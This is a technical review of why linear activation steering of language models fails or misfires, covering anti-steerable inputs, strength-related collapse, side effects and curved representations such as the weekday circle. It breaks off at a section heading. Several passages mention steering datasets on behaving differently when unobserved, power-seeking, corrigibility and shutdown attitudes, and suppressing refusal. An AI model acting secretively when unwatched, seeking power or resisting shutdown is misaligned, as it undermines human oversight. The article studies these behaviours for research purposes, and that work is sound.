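# Why linear activation steering of language models fails or misfires

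## How activation steering works and the ways it fails

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it or rewriting the prompt. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its next word from them. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to those internal numbers. A good vector shifts the output towards a target behaviour. Researchers have used the method to make models refuse more or less often, flatter their users less, and make fewer false statements. A few hundred examples are enough to build a vector, and a user can strengthen, weaken or reverse its effect by changing a single multiplier.

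Steering is much less dependable than this description suggests. A vector that works on one prompt may do nothing on the next, or push the model in the opposite direction. A large enough multiplier turns the output into gibberish. These failures are easier to understand once we know what the addition does inside the model and what has to be true for it to work.

### Activations and the residual stream

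Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assign each token a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model that much of the steering research uses, has 32 layers, and its vectors have 4,096 entries. Each layer computes an update from a token's current vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the current vector. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) writes the new vector as the old vector plus whatever the layer computed from the old vector.

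An activation is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running sum that the layers read from and add to. Because layers only add to this sum, anything a researcher inserts at layer 13 is still part of it at layer 32, unless a later layer cancels it. Before a layer reads an activation, a normalization layer rescales it to a standard size. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into the probabilities from which the model draws its next token.

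The expectation that a single fixed vector can carry a behaviour comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that neural networks encode many human concepts as directions in activation space. Braun's (2026) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, traces the idea to older work on word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen". Braun separates a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. He judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformers. The weak form has a good deal of support, and steering a given concept requires only that this concept be approximately a direction.

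### Building the vector and adding it

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes how the usual steering method developed in two steps. In 2023, Turner and colleagues built a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Rimsky and colleagues then averaged over many pairs, which gives the difference of means, also called contrastive activation addition.

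Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) give an example of one pair in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. The target behaviour is a model's belief that no human is watching it. The prompt presents the statement "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", asks whether the model would say such a thing, and offers two options, (A) for no and (B) for yes. The researchers run the model on the prompt once with "B" filled in as the answer and once with "A", and record the activation at the answer letter each time. They then subtract the "A" activation from the "B" activation, which removes whatever the two runs have in common, such as the topic and the format of the question. The difference between the letters themselves remains, so the researchers randomize which letter stands for the target behaviour. That difference should then cancel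 when they average over the whole dataset.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that activations had two entries and that three pairs gave the differences (2, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 0). The average is v = (2, 0). The second entry varied from pair to pair without any consistent sign, and the averaging removed it. Steering then replaces each activation h by

h + αv,

where α is the steering strength. With α = 1.5, the activation (0.5, 4) becomes (3.5, 4). A negative α pushes away from the behaviour.

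Researchers still have to choose where to add the vector. Tan and colleagues add it at the last token of the prompt, whereas Taimeskhanov and colleagues add it at every position. The choice of layer matters more than the choice of position. Tan and colleagues tried every layer and chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, repeated the search for seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layers were near the middle in three of the models, but about two thirds of the way up in Qwen2.5 7B.

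The number α means little by itself, because the typical length of an activation varies from layer to layer. Raj therefore also reports the length of αv divided by the typical activation length at that layer. If v has length 10 and α is 2, αv is 40 per cent as long as a typical activation at a layer where activations have length 50. At a layer where they have length 200, it is 10 per cent as long.

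### Measuring the effect

For questions with two possible answers, Tan and colleagues track the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. If "B" shows the behaviour and has a logit of 14, while "A" has a logit of 15, the difference is −1. This corresponds to a 27 per cent chance of "B" when only the two letters are considered. Raising the difference to +1 raises that chance to 73 per cent. The researchers prefer the logit difference to the probability because it skips the softmax and so should respond more linearly to changes in the activation.

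Their steerability score is the slope of that expected straight line, which they fit to the logit differences measured at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. A slope of 1 means that each unit of strength adds 1 to the logit difference, which multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 2.7. A slope near zero means that the vector has little effect. An input with a negative slope is called anti-steerable, because the vector moves the model away from the target answer.

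Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, use a simpler test, reporting the share of inputs for which steering lowered the logit difference. The two definitions can classify the same input differently. If the logit difference rises steeply as α increases towards zero, then falls slightly once α is positive, the slope is positive overall, but the input counts as anti-steerable in the simpler test, which covers only positive α.

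Either way, the score has to be computed separately for each input. If two inputs have slopes of +1.2 and −0.4, their average of +0.4 looks like a modest success, even though steering failed completely on the second input.

These measures share the weakness of assessing only one token. Raj took steering settings that worked on two-option questions and let the models write freely, with another language model scoring the answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. Sycophancy changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 with negative steering, but it also fell to 2.51 with positive steering, which should have raised it. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. The test used only 24 prompts per behaviour, and nobody checked the judge model's scores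 against human ratings, but it is enough to show that a good slope on two-option questions does not guarantee control over ordinary text.

### How the problem came to light

Early papers on steering reported encouraging average effects. Tan and colleagues were the first to look systematically at individual inputs. They tested 40 datasets, most of them drawn from a large collection of model-written questions about a model's opinions, personality and attitudes to power and shutdown. In every dataset, steerability varied widely between inputs and was negative for some, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the intended behavior. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable in this way. Some datasets split into two clusters, and the vector had the intended effect in one and the opposite effect in the other.

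In many datasets, how well an input responded to steering depended partly on whether "A" or "B" stood for the target behaviour, or on whether the target answer was "Yes" or "No". The researchers had already balanced the letters and words in the data they used to build the vectors, so better balancing cannot fix the problem. The choice of letter or word explains much of the variation in some datasets and very little in others.

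Other behaviours hardly changed. Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers for the worst datasets, and the best layer was nearly always the one they had used, so a bad choice of layer probably doesn't explain this. They suggest that the datasets may have been too small or of poor quality, that the model may not represent these behaviours linearly, or that what humans regard as one behaviour may be several separate ones inside the model. Datasets that steered well in Llama 2 7B also tended to steer well in Qwen 1.5 14B, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so the pattern is not unique to one model.

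Braun and colleagues found similar figures using 36 datasets and seven prompt formats for building the vectors. All seven formats gave a positive effect on average, but about a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. The replication is useful but not independent, because it reuses the model and the type of question from Tan and colleagues. It also identified geometric properties of the activations, measurable before steering, that predict on which datasets steering will work reliably.

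In Raj's more recent measurements, across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, steering raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new questions. The average could remain this stable even if steering lowered that probability on a third of the inputs, as long as the proportion was about the same in both sets of questions.

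### Four ways to fail

Reports of "failed steering" often lump together four outcomes that call for different responses and probably have different causes.

Steering sometimes does nothing, and Billa found many such cases with factual concepts. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, vectors for the answers to questions on subjects such as arithmetic and geography had no effect when added at the middle layer, where most practitioners try steering first. A small neural network trained on that layer's activations could recover the right answers, so the information was present. Steering worked only at late layers, where the model's own output step could decode the answer directly from the activation. For concepts such as whether a number is odd or even, steering at any layer typically changed the probability by less than 0.01, while a vector for continents shifted the probability of its target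 by 0.77 in Llama 8B.

Steering can also move the behaviour in the wrong direction, on inputs called anti-steerable. In practice this is worse than no effect, because a user who sees a weak response will naturally raise the strength, which pushes the behaviour further the wrong way.

Steering at high strength also makes the text incoherent and irrelevant. Bas and Novak (2025) give the broadest evidence of this in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from punctuation habits to personality traits, deception and the impersonation of famous scientists, and added them at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance to the question. Expression of the trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance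 fell steadily from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths. Only a minority of behaviours, mostly matters of formatting, gained from stronger steering.

The height of the peak depended on the kind of behaviour. Averaged over Bas and Novak's trials, steering slightly beat a plain instruction in the prompt for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9), but did far worse for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). They conclude that a vector can shift a disposition but cannot supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. They may be right, but they steered at only one layer, and Billa's results show that the choice of layer can greatly affect the outcome.

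*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, supports only part of this picture. It tested vectors for 500 concepts in two Gemma models. With every steering method tested, the models followed instructions less well as steering strength increased. At earlier layers, stronger steering made the target concept first more and then less present in the output, but at later layers its presence mostly kept rising. So the loss of quality looks general, while the fall in the target trait depends on the layer where the vector is added. Even moderate strengths can cause failures. In Raj's test of free writing, 12 of 288 sets of answers contained one that never ended, although Raj had chosen the strengths to protect the models' general abilities.

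In the last kind of failure, steering changes the target behaviour as intended but also changes something else. Raj allowed only strengths that kept the estimated loss on three standard benchmarks within three percentage points, then tested the models on grade-school mathematics, which was not one of the three. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on average, but with only 64 questions in the test, just 14 of the 56 individual settings showed a clear drop. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark built to catch side effects, by contrast found reasoning almost unaffected. The side effects it found were mostly social. For instance, suppressing refusal made sycophancy worse. It also severely damaged commonsense moral judgement in Llama 3.1 8B but left it nearly intact in Qwen 2.5 7B.

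Making the steering vector orthogonal to the vectors of the behaviours one wants to protect, by removing any component they share, may not prevent this interference. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites work by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim in which interference persisted after that correction. This may be because the angle between two vectors is a poor guide to side effects. When Raj steered one behaviour and measured another, the angle gave some indication of the direction of the side effect but almost none of its size.

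### The first-order account and its premises

Why should adding αv change behaviour at all? Take the part of the model that comes after the steered layer and treat it as a function F, which receives an activation and returns an output such as the logits. For a small enough push,

F(h + αv) − F(h) ≈ α J(h)v.

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) defines J(h) as the Jacobian of the part of the network from the steered layer to the logits. Each entry of J(h) is the rate at which one logit changes as one entry of the activation h changes.

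The effect of a steering vector depends heavily on h, because J(h) differs between inputs. Let v = (1, 0.5), and suppose that on some input the logit difference has sensitivities (1, −0.4) to the two entries of the activation. Each unit of steering strength then changes the logit difference by 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.8. On another input the sensitivities might be (−0.3, −0.2), and the same vector changes the logit difference by −0.4, so this input is anti-steerable. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from this approximation. Because the ideal shift differs from input to input, its method uses the fixed vector that fits best over a sample of activations.

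The approximation also ignores everything that is not proportional to α. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), the neglected terms grow with the square of the shift, so doubling the strength doubles the predicted effect but roughly quadruples the error. Suppose the true response on the first input is 0.8α − 0.1α². At α = 1 the effect is 0.7, close to the predicted 0.8. At α = 4 it reaches its maximum of 1.6, half the predicted 3.2. At α = 8 it is back to zero, and beyond that it is negative. The curve has the same shape as the one Bas and Novak measured for trait expression. The similarity is suggestive, but a squared term only describes the bend and does not identify what in the network causes it.

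As Tan and colleagues point out, nearly any well-behaved function looks like a straight line over a small enough range. Success with a small intervention on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concept linearly. For steering to be useful, the linear relationship must hold at practical strengths and across inputs.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the effect of steering in an ideal case, where an activation is a weighted sum of nearly orthogonal concept directions and the model detects each concept by measuring the activation along that concept's direction. In this case, adding m units of a concept's direction raises the concept's log odds by a constant times m, and the constant is the same for every input. Billa's late-layer results come fairly close to this. Passing the steering vector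 alone through the model's output step predicted how much steering would shift each concept, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 in three models.

Strong steering would harm the text even in a perfectly linear model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the logits are exactly linear in α. They prove that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as a few tokens come to dominate, and that the model's average error in predicting text grows with α² near zero. So a loss of fluency does not by itself show that the linear picture is wrong. A decline in the target behaviour is harder to reconcile with that picture, because in the simplified model the total probability of the target concept only increases with α. Some of the decline that Bas and Novak report may still come from the scoring, since a judge has difficulty detecting a personality in incoherent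 text.

To rely on one vector, at a useful strength, on inputs nobody has tested, one has to assume five things:

1. The concept lies along one line, so that moving further along v always means more of it.
2. The line is the same for all inputs, so that J(h)v keeps its sign and roughly its size from one prompt to the next.
3. Later layers treat the shifted activation as a natural one, even if no ordinary text would ever have produced it.
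4. The size of the shift reaches those layers in proportion to α, despite the rescaling that normalization layers perform.
5. Nothing downstream opposes the shift, whether in later layers or in the tokens that the model goes on to generate.

Braun's thesis divides the linear representation hypothesis into similar parts, including that a direction should hold across contexts and that distance along it should correspond to the concept's strength. A concept could meet all of these requirements and still steer badly, because steering also depends on how the rest of the network processes the altered activation, which the five premises cover. Braun also requires the directions of different concepts to be orthogonal, which the five premises deliberately omit. If the directions for refusal and sycophancy overlap, a vector can satisfy all five premises and still change both behaviours proportionally.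 Side effects are therefore poor evidence against any of the premises. The other three failures are better evidence, and the following sections use them to test each premise in turn.

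## Concepts that do not lie along a straight line

Days of the week are a counterexample to the first premise, that a concept lies along one line. The days repeat in a cycle, which a straight line cannot represent, and several language models arrange them roughly in a circle. Adding the same vector to every point on a circle moves some points forward around it and others backward.

### Curved concepts and concepts with several dimensions

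A concept can need more than one number without being curved. A model could represent latitude along one direction and longitude along another, so that places fill a flat patch of a plane. Adding the vector for "ten degrees north" would then have the same effect on Lima as on Madrid. Steering would need two vectors, but adding them would still work.

The days of the week also lie roughly in a plane, but only on a ring within it. The middle of the ring does not correspond to any day, and the direction for "one day later" is different at each point on the ring. A concept is curved, in the sense that matters for steering, when the direction that means "more" changes from one value to the next.

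*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a related distinction statistically. Under its definition, a feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. The paper's example of independent parts is latitude and longitude. A circle is irreducible because, however the axes are turned, knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible vertical ones. Points spread evenly over a filled disc are also irreducible, but a straight path between any two of them stays inside the disc, so an irreducible feature need not be curved.

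Engels and colleagues looked for such features by training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and then grouping similar directions. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 30 for irreducibility, and each formed a circle.

The researchers also tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B completed 29. The researchers then moved the activation of the stated day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the models do use the circle to produce their answers. But these interventions set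 the new position directly instead of adding a fixed vector, as linear steering does.

### A fixed vector on the weekday circle

Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and each following day about 51.4° further round. Monday is then at (1, 0) and Thursday, at 154.3°, is at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight path between them is (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 from the centre.

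Suppose the later layers score each day by how far the activation extends in that day's direction. At Monday's position, Monday scores 1. At the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday tie for highest with 0.20, and Monday and Thursday score 0.05 each. No day stands out, and a word that isn't a day needs only a modest score to rank above them all.

Now take the vector from Monday to Tuesday, (−0.38, 0.78), and add it to Thursday. The result is (−1.28, 1.22), at an angle of about 136° and a radius of 1.76. A vector built to move one day forwards has moved Thursday back towards Wednesday. The same vector does the following to each day:

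| Starting day | Angle before | Angle after | Change | Radius after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 51° | +51° | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 81° | +30° | 1.58 |
| Wednesday | 103° | 109° | +6° | 1.86 |
| Thursday | 154° | 136° | −18° | 1.76 |
| Friday | 206° | 165° | −41° | 1.32 |
| Saturday | 257° | 198° | −59° | 0.63 |
| Sunday | 309° | 360° | +51° | 0.25 |

Thursday, Friday and Saturday move backwards around the circle. Friday ends up closest to Thursday, and Saturday closest to Friday. These three days would count as anti-steerable inputs, even though the model uses the circle in the same way for every day. Sunday lands at exactly Monday's angle, but so near the centre that the signal is weak.

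Increasing the steering strength does not help. From Monday, a strength of 1 reaches Tuesday, but a strength of 2 reaches only 81°, well short of Wednesday. Reaching Wednesday takes a strength of about 5, which leaves the activation at four times its natural radius. No strength reaches Thursday, because the angle approaches but never passes 116°, the direction of the vector itself.

Building the steering vector from more data makes it worse. A "one day later" vector averaged over all seven days is exactly zero, because the steps go once around the circle and end where they began. On an open curve, such as ages from 10 to 100, the average step points from the first value to the last, regardless of how the curve bends in between.

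The harm from a wrong radius depends on the model. Engels and colleagues placed the weekday activation in Mistral 7B at positions throughout a disc of twice the normal radius, and concluded that the model determines the day from the angle. If that is right, Thursday's radius of 1.76 matters less than its turn in the wrong direction. However, their test set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average, so it was more controlled than ordinary steering.

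### Steering along the curve

If linear steering fails because straight lines leave the curve, steering along the curve should work better. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of question. Two have cyclic answers, which are days of the week ("What day is four days after Monday?") and months. The other two have answers in a sequence, and involve counting forward from a letter of the alphabet and working out Bob's age from Alice's.

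They took activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and reduced them to the 64 directions along which they varied most. They then averaged all activations with the same correct answer to get one centroid for each day, month, letter or age. Finally, they drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through every centroid. The curve forms a closed loop for days and months and has two ends for letters and ages.

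The researchers built a second curve from the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. They took the square roots of these probabilities, which makes the ordinary distance between two lists a sensible measure of how much they differ. They averaged the outputs for each correct answer and fitted a curve as before. This behaviour curve traces how the model's answers vary without intervention.

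The two curves matched. Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the behaviour curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.36 for ages.

To test steering, Wurgaft and colleagues picked a start and an end value, marked 50 points along a curved or straight route between them, and replaced the model's own activation with each point in turn. The straight route adds growing fractions of the difference of means to the starting centroid. Probability passed steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between values that are not neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of the straight line, the combined probability of unrelated words sometimes exceeded that of any single value.

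The simple circle does not fully explain these jumps, because a straight path from Monday to Thursday on a flat circle still passes the angles of Tuesday and Wednesday in order, though close to the centre. Real centroids probably also differ in directions outside the plane, which would make a point halfway between Monday and Thursday resemble those two days more than any other.

To quantify the difference, the researchers measured how far the outputs strayed from the behaviour curve over the whole route. They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the behaviour curve and using an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line between the two centroids. The last two columns of the table show how well the optimised path and the straight line fit the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect fit.

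| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along curve | Straying, straight line | Fit of path found in reverse | Fit of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

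The reverse test is the best evidence in the study, because the path was optimised only to match outputs and still bent towards the activation curve. The weekday result is the cleanest, because for the other three tasks the researchers added a small penalty to keep the activation's length close to that of the endpoints, which may by itself discourage a straight path between them.

The forward comparison has a larger flaw, which is that the curved route changed only the 64 retained dimensions of the prompt's activation, while the straight route replaced all 4,096 entries with an average. Some of the odd output along the straight line could therefore come from losing information about the prompt.

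*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) reran the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, with both routes confined to the same 64 dimensions. The curve's advantage almost disappeared. On weekdays, the two routes strayed by 0.1011 and 0.1014 on the paper's version of the score. The curve did slightly better than the line for letters and slightly worse for months and ages.

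Neither route steered well, so this result does not show that the shape of the route is irrelevant. On weekdays, the model's top prediction at the end of the route was the target day for only 29 per cent of pairs, and two interventions that barely move the output will both look natural. Oozeer and colleagues also tried a route learned from differences between outputs, which could change all 4,096 dimensions of the activation. It reached the target day for 76 per cent of pairs and strayed about a twelfth as much on weekdays, but it strayed more than either alternative on letters and ages. Learned routes confined to the 64 dimensions had no more effect than the straight line. Which part of the activation is overwritten therefore seems to matter at least as much as the shape of the route. Testing a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would help to separate the two effects, but they did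 not run that comparison.

### Seven clusters or a continuous ring

Following the curve makes most sense if the points between two days represent something in the model. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined the arcs between days more closely in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found them mostly empty.

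They fitted the same kind of spline in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the weekday activation around it at constant speed. At layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, like a staircase. At layer 28, the change was smooth, as Wurgaft and colleagues had reported. Few layers remain after layer 28, so a small change in the activation passes almost directly into the logits. Smooth steering at that depth is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the days as a continuum.

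Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift with time of day, but it was at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. The shift also had almost no effect on the time the model predicted. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the plane of the ring changed it by one to two hours.

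Prompts expressing uncertainty between two days did not produce activations along the arc between them either. Prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre, but it stayed in line with one of the two days. At an even split, the average radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than for prompts that indicated only one day. A smaller radius therefore naturally corresponds to doubt about the day, but the straight-line midpoint between Monday and Thursday on the ideal circle is 78 per cent closer to the centre than either day, a much larger reduction than these prompts produced.

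In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the words before a weekday moved its activation a long way, but they moved all seven possible weekdays together and largely preserved their arrangement. The difference between Monday and Thursday is therefore nearly the same vector in every context. Adding that whole vector to a Monday activation should give something close to a natural Thursday activation without following the curve, because the curve and the straight line share their endpoints. Curvature causes trouble when someone adds only part of the vector, adds too much of it, or adds it to a Friday activation.

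Weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven of them. A concept with continuous values, such as colour, might have activations all along its curve. Gupta and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

### Curvature in behaviours and personas

People usually steer a model to change its behaviour, such as making it less sycophantic or more willing to refuse, and there is less evidence on these behaviours than on concepts like the days of the week. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data. They placed two groups of points on patches of a sphere, embedded the sphere in 512 dimensions, and tried to move points from one group to the other. They varied the curvature from 0.1 to 20 and set the sphere's radius to 10 divided by the curvature.

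Below a curvature of about 2, straight and curved steering performed alike. Beyond about 8, straight steering deteriorated badly because it pushed points far off the sphere. Across all combinations of curvature and strength, curved steering got about as close to the target group as straight steering, or closer, in 72.9 per cent of cases.

A step of length s along the tangent of a sphere of radius r ends at a distance √(r² + s²) − r from the surface. For s = 5, that distance is about 1.2 when r = 10 and 4.1 when r = 1. The effect of curvature depends on the length of the push relative to the radius, so a straight line can approximate a concept well at low steering strength but poorly at high strength.

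The curved method first maps activations into a space whose coordinates include products of their entries. It finds the main axes of variation in that space, adds a fixed vector and maps the result back to an ordinary activation. A fixed step in the new space therefore becomes a step of varying size and direction in the original one. Raval and colleagues compared this method with a difference of means in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows below show the change in the target answer's probability, in percentage points, and the last four show the change in a judge model's score out of 100.

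| Behaviour | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

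The curved method wins ten of the sixteen comparisons, loses five and ties one. Some of the losses are large, such as the one for rudeness in Llama. The results for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction and shutdown, are hard to attribute to curvature because the curved method does far better in Phi but slightly worse in Llama. Oddly, straight steering moved Phi's humour score by 85 points but none of its two-option answers by more than 3.

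Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders on real activations to show that the activations are curved, then divided the curved distance between two points by the straight distance. The ratio was well above 1 for many pairs and varied between behaviours. But they measured the straight distance between the autoencoder's compressed codes, whose scale need not match that of the activations, so a high ratio could reflect a difference in scale as well as curvature.

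Their explanation of why the curved method works has a similar gap. They split the negative examples for corrigibility in Llama into clusters and found that the best steering vector for each cluster differed substantially from the overall vector. This is good evidence that a single vector is a compromise, but corrigibility in Llama is also the one two-option behaviour on which the single vector beat the curved method.

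In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) test more directly when curvature matters. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 personas, such as a conflict-averse paediatrician, and averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between any two personas along the shortest chain of links. Dividing this by the straight-line distance gives a ratio that is near 1 where the surface is flat and higher where it bends.

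Distance along the chain predicted behaviour better than straight-line distance did. The test compared one persona with two others, one that behaves similarly and one that behaves differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similar persona was closer 62.1 per cent of the time by straight-line distance and 68.2 per cent of the time by chain distance. Across the three models, the gain was 11 to 12 points in the quarter of pairs with the highest ratios and only 1 to 1.5 points in the quarter with the lowest.

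Steering followed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues moved the models from one persona to another in ten steps and checked whether each step moved the personality scores towards the target. For the most curved pairs in Llama, 69 per cent of the steps did so along the curved path, against 52 per cent along the straight line. For the flattest pairs, all methods performed about equally well. The researchers recommend the curved path when the ratio exceeds 1.2, as it does for about 60 per cent of random persona pairs.

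Only part of the gain comes from curvature. The distance measure also counts movement in rare directions as longer, and this reweighting alone accounts for 2.2 of the 6.1 points gained in Llama. Reweighting can raise the ratio above 1 even in a flat space, so the threshold of 1.2 is a rule of thumb for this particular measure.

### What curvature can do to a two-way trait

Wurgaft and colleagues needed to know each concept's values and their order before they could fit a curve. They list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion among the concepts still to test. Most steering vectors come from two groups of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. Two centroids lie on a straight line, so the data give no reason to prefer a curve between them. One direction may be enough if the only aim is to get from one group to the other.

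Curvature could still matter if the behaviour comes in degrees. Suppose the degrees of a trait lie along an arc of a circle and the steering vector runs from one end of the arc to the other. The vector's direction differs most from the arc's at the two ends, where the difference is half the angle that the arc spans. On a quarter circle that is 45°, so a small push at the ends has 71 per cent of the effect it would have if it followed the arc. The vector pushes some inputs backwards only if the arc spans more than half a circle, which makes it more than 1.57 times as long as the straight line between its ends. An arc 1.2 times as long as that line spans about 118°, and the vector still keeps about half its effect at the ends.

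So over a wide range of curvature, following the curve gives better intermediate results, but a straight push still moves every input the right way. In several of the 40 datasets that Tan and colleagues tested, almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way. A single arc could explain that only if it bent through more than half a circle, and none of these experiments establishes a bend that large for a two-way trait.

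Bas and Novak observed that traits fade at high steering strength, which an arc also does not explain. If the angle determines the degree of the trait, a straight push away from one end of the arc keeps increasing the angle, but more and more slowly, so the trait should level off. It would decline only if the desired value lay in the middle of the range, as Tuesday does, and a stronger push overshot it. The radius, however, grows without limit, which takes the activation ever further from anything the later layers processed in training.

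## Directions whose effect depends on the input

Curvature alone is unlikely to make a vector shift the behaviour the wrong way on nearly half of all inputs. Reversals on that scale are easier to explain if the second premise is false and no single direction raises the behaviour on every input. Papers on steering often conflate three versions of this idea.

### Encoding, response and noise

A model might encode a behaviour along different directions for different inputs. Suppose flattering a user's politics shifts the activation by (1, 0), while flattering a user's bad poem shifts it by (−0.2, 1). Steering with (1, 0) would then increase flattery about politics but slightly reduce flattery about poems.

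Alternatively, both kinds of flattery might shift the activation by (1, 0), but the later layers might respond differently to that shift in each case. J(h) would then change while the concept's direction stayed the same.

The direction and the response may also both be stable, and the researcher may just have estimated the direction badly. For example, the right vector might be (1, 0), but averaging too few training pairs gives (0.6, 0.8).

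More training pairs would fix a noisy estimate of the direction, but not the other two problems. If the model encodes the concept differently for different kinds of input, a separate vector for each kind would help. If later layers respond differently to the same vector, comparing activations at the steered layer cannot reveal the problem, because it arises after that layer.

### What averaging does to differences that disagree

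Suppose that the activation differences from the training pairs all have length 1 and that the average cosine between two of them is c. A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The squared length of the average of n differences is then

1/n + (1 − 1/n)c.

With c = 0.09 and many pairs, the squared length of the steering vector is about 0.09, so its length is about 0.3. The average cosine between a single difference and the steering vector is also about 0.3. If the behaviour on each input increases along that input's own difference, steering an input with a cosine of 0.5 gives half the increase that full alignment would, and steering one with a cosine of −0.2 reduces the behaviour.

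The share of inputs that move backwards can vary even when the average is the same. If every difference consists of the same component of length 0.3 plus a remainder in a direction of its own, all the cosines are 0.3 and the vector pushes every input weakly in the right direction. If instead all the differences lie on one line, with 65 per cent pointing one way and 35 per cent the other, the average difference again has length 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 and the average pairwise cosine is again 0.09, but the vector pushes 35 per cent of inputs backwards. In an intermediate case, where the cosines have a bell-shaped spread around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 16 per cent of inputs would move backwards.

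### Agreement and separability as predictors

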